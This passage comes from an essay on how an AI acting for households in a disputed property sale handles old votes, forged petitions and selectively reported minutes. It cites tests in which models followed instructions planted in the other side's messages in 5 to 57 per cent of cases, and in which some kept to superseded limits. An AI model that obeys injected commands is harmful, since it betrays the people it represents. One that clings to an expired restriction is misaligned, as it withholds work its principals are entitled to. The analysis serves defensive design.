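The wording of the old vote also matters. A vote against the buyer's earlier offer does not cover a higher one, but a vote never to sell does. An AI should therefore look for the latest instruction that covers the act in question, and ask the households if there is none. It would be a mistake for an AI to assume that an inconvenient instruction had expired, just as it was a mistake for models in Liu's tests to keep to a superseded limit.

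#### Forged and selective evidence

The minutes have been genuine so far, but a neighbour who opposes the sale could invent them, or a rival bidder could email the AI a petition with 70 made-up names. The document could also contain a hidden command. In Liu's tests, when the other side's message contained a planted instruction, models followed it in 5 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

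A rule that works well at first may lead to forgeries later. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 sales, the represented have rejected 100 of them, and the AI receives genuine evidence of 90 of those rejections. If somebody forges such evidence in 1 per cent of the other 900 sales, the AI sees 9 forgeries, and about 91 per cent of the evidence is genuine. Once people learn that any petition will stop a sale, the share of forgeries might rise to 10 per cent. The AI would then see 90 forgeries and 90 genuine refusals, and half of the sales it stopped would be ones the represented had not rejected. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* makes a similar point about users who claim to be nurses, arguing that the method for deciding whom to trust has to work even when users know what it is.

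Either side could forge evidence. Even the chair could produce false minutes of a second meeting that approved the sale, so the AI can't solve the problem by ignoring evidence against her. It should confirm documents from both sides through a channel that neither controls. For example, a clerk at the law firm could telephone ten households chosen at random from an official list. Suppose all ten answer truthfully. If 70 of the 100 households voted against the sale, at least six of the ten would report voting against it about 86% of the time. If only 30 did, this would happen about 4% of the time.

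Genuine documents can also mislead. An opponent might truthfully report a 70 per cent vote against the sale but not mention that only 30 households came to the meeting. The chair might send the March minutes and leave out a vote in June. The AI should therefore ask how many households took part, what question they answered and whether anyone has voted on it since. Even with a low turnout, the vote may be valid. If the statutes allow 30 households to decide for all 100, the 21 votes against the sale bind the chair as much as 70 would.
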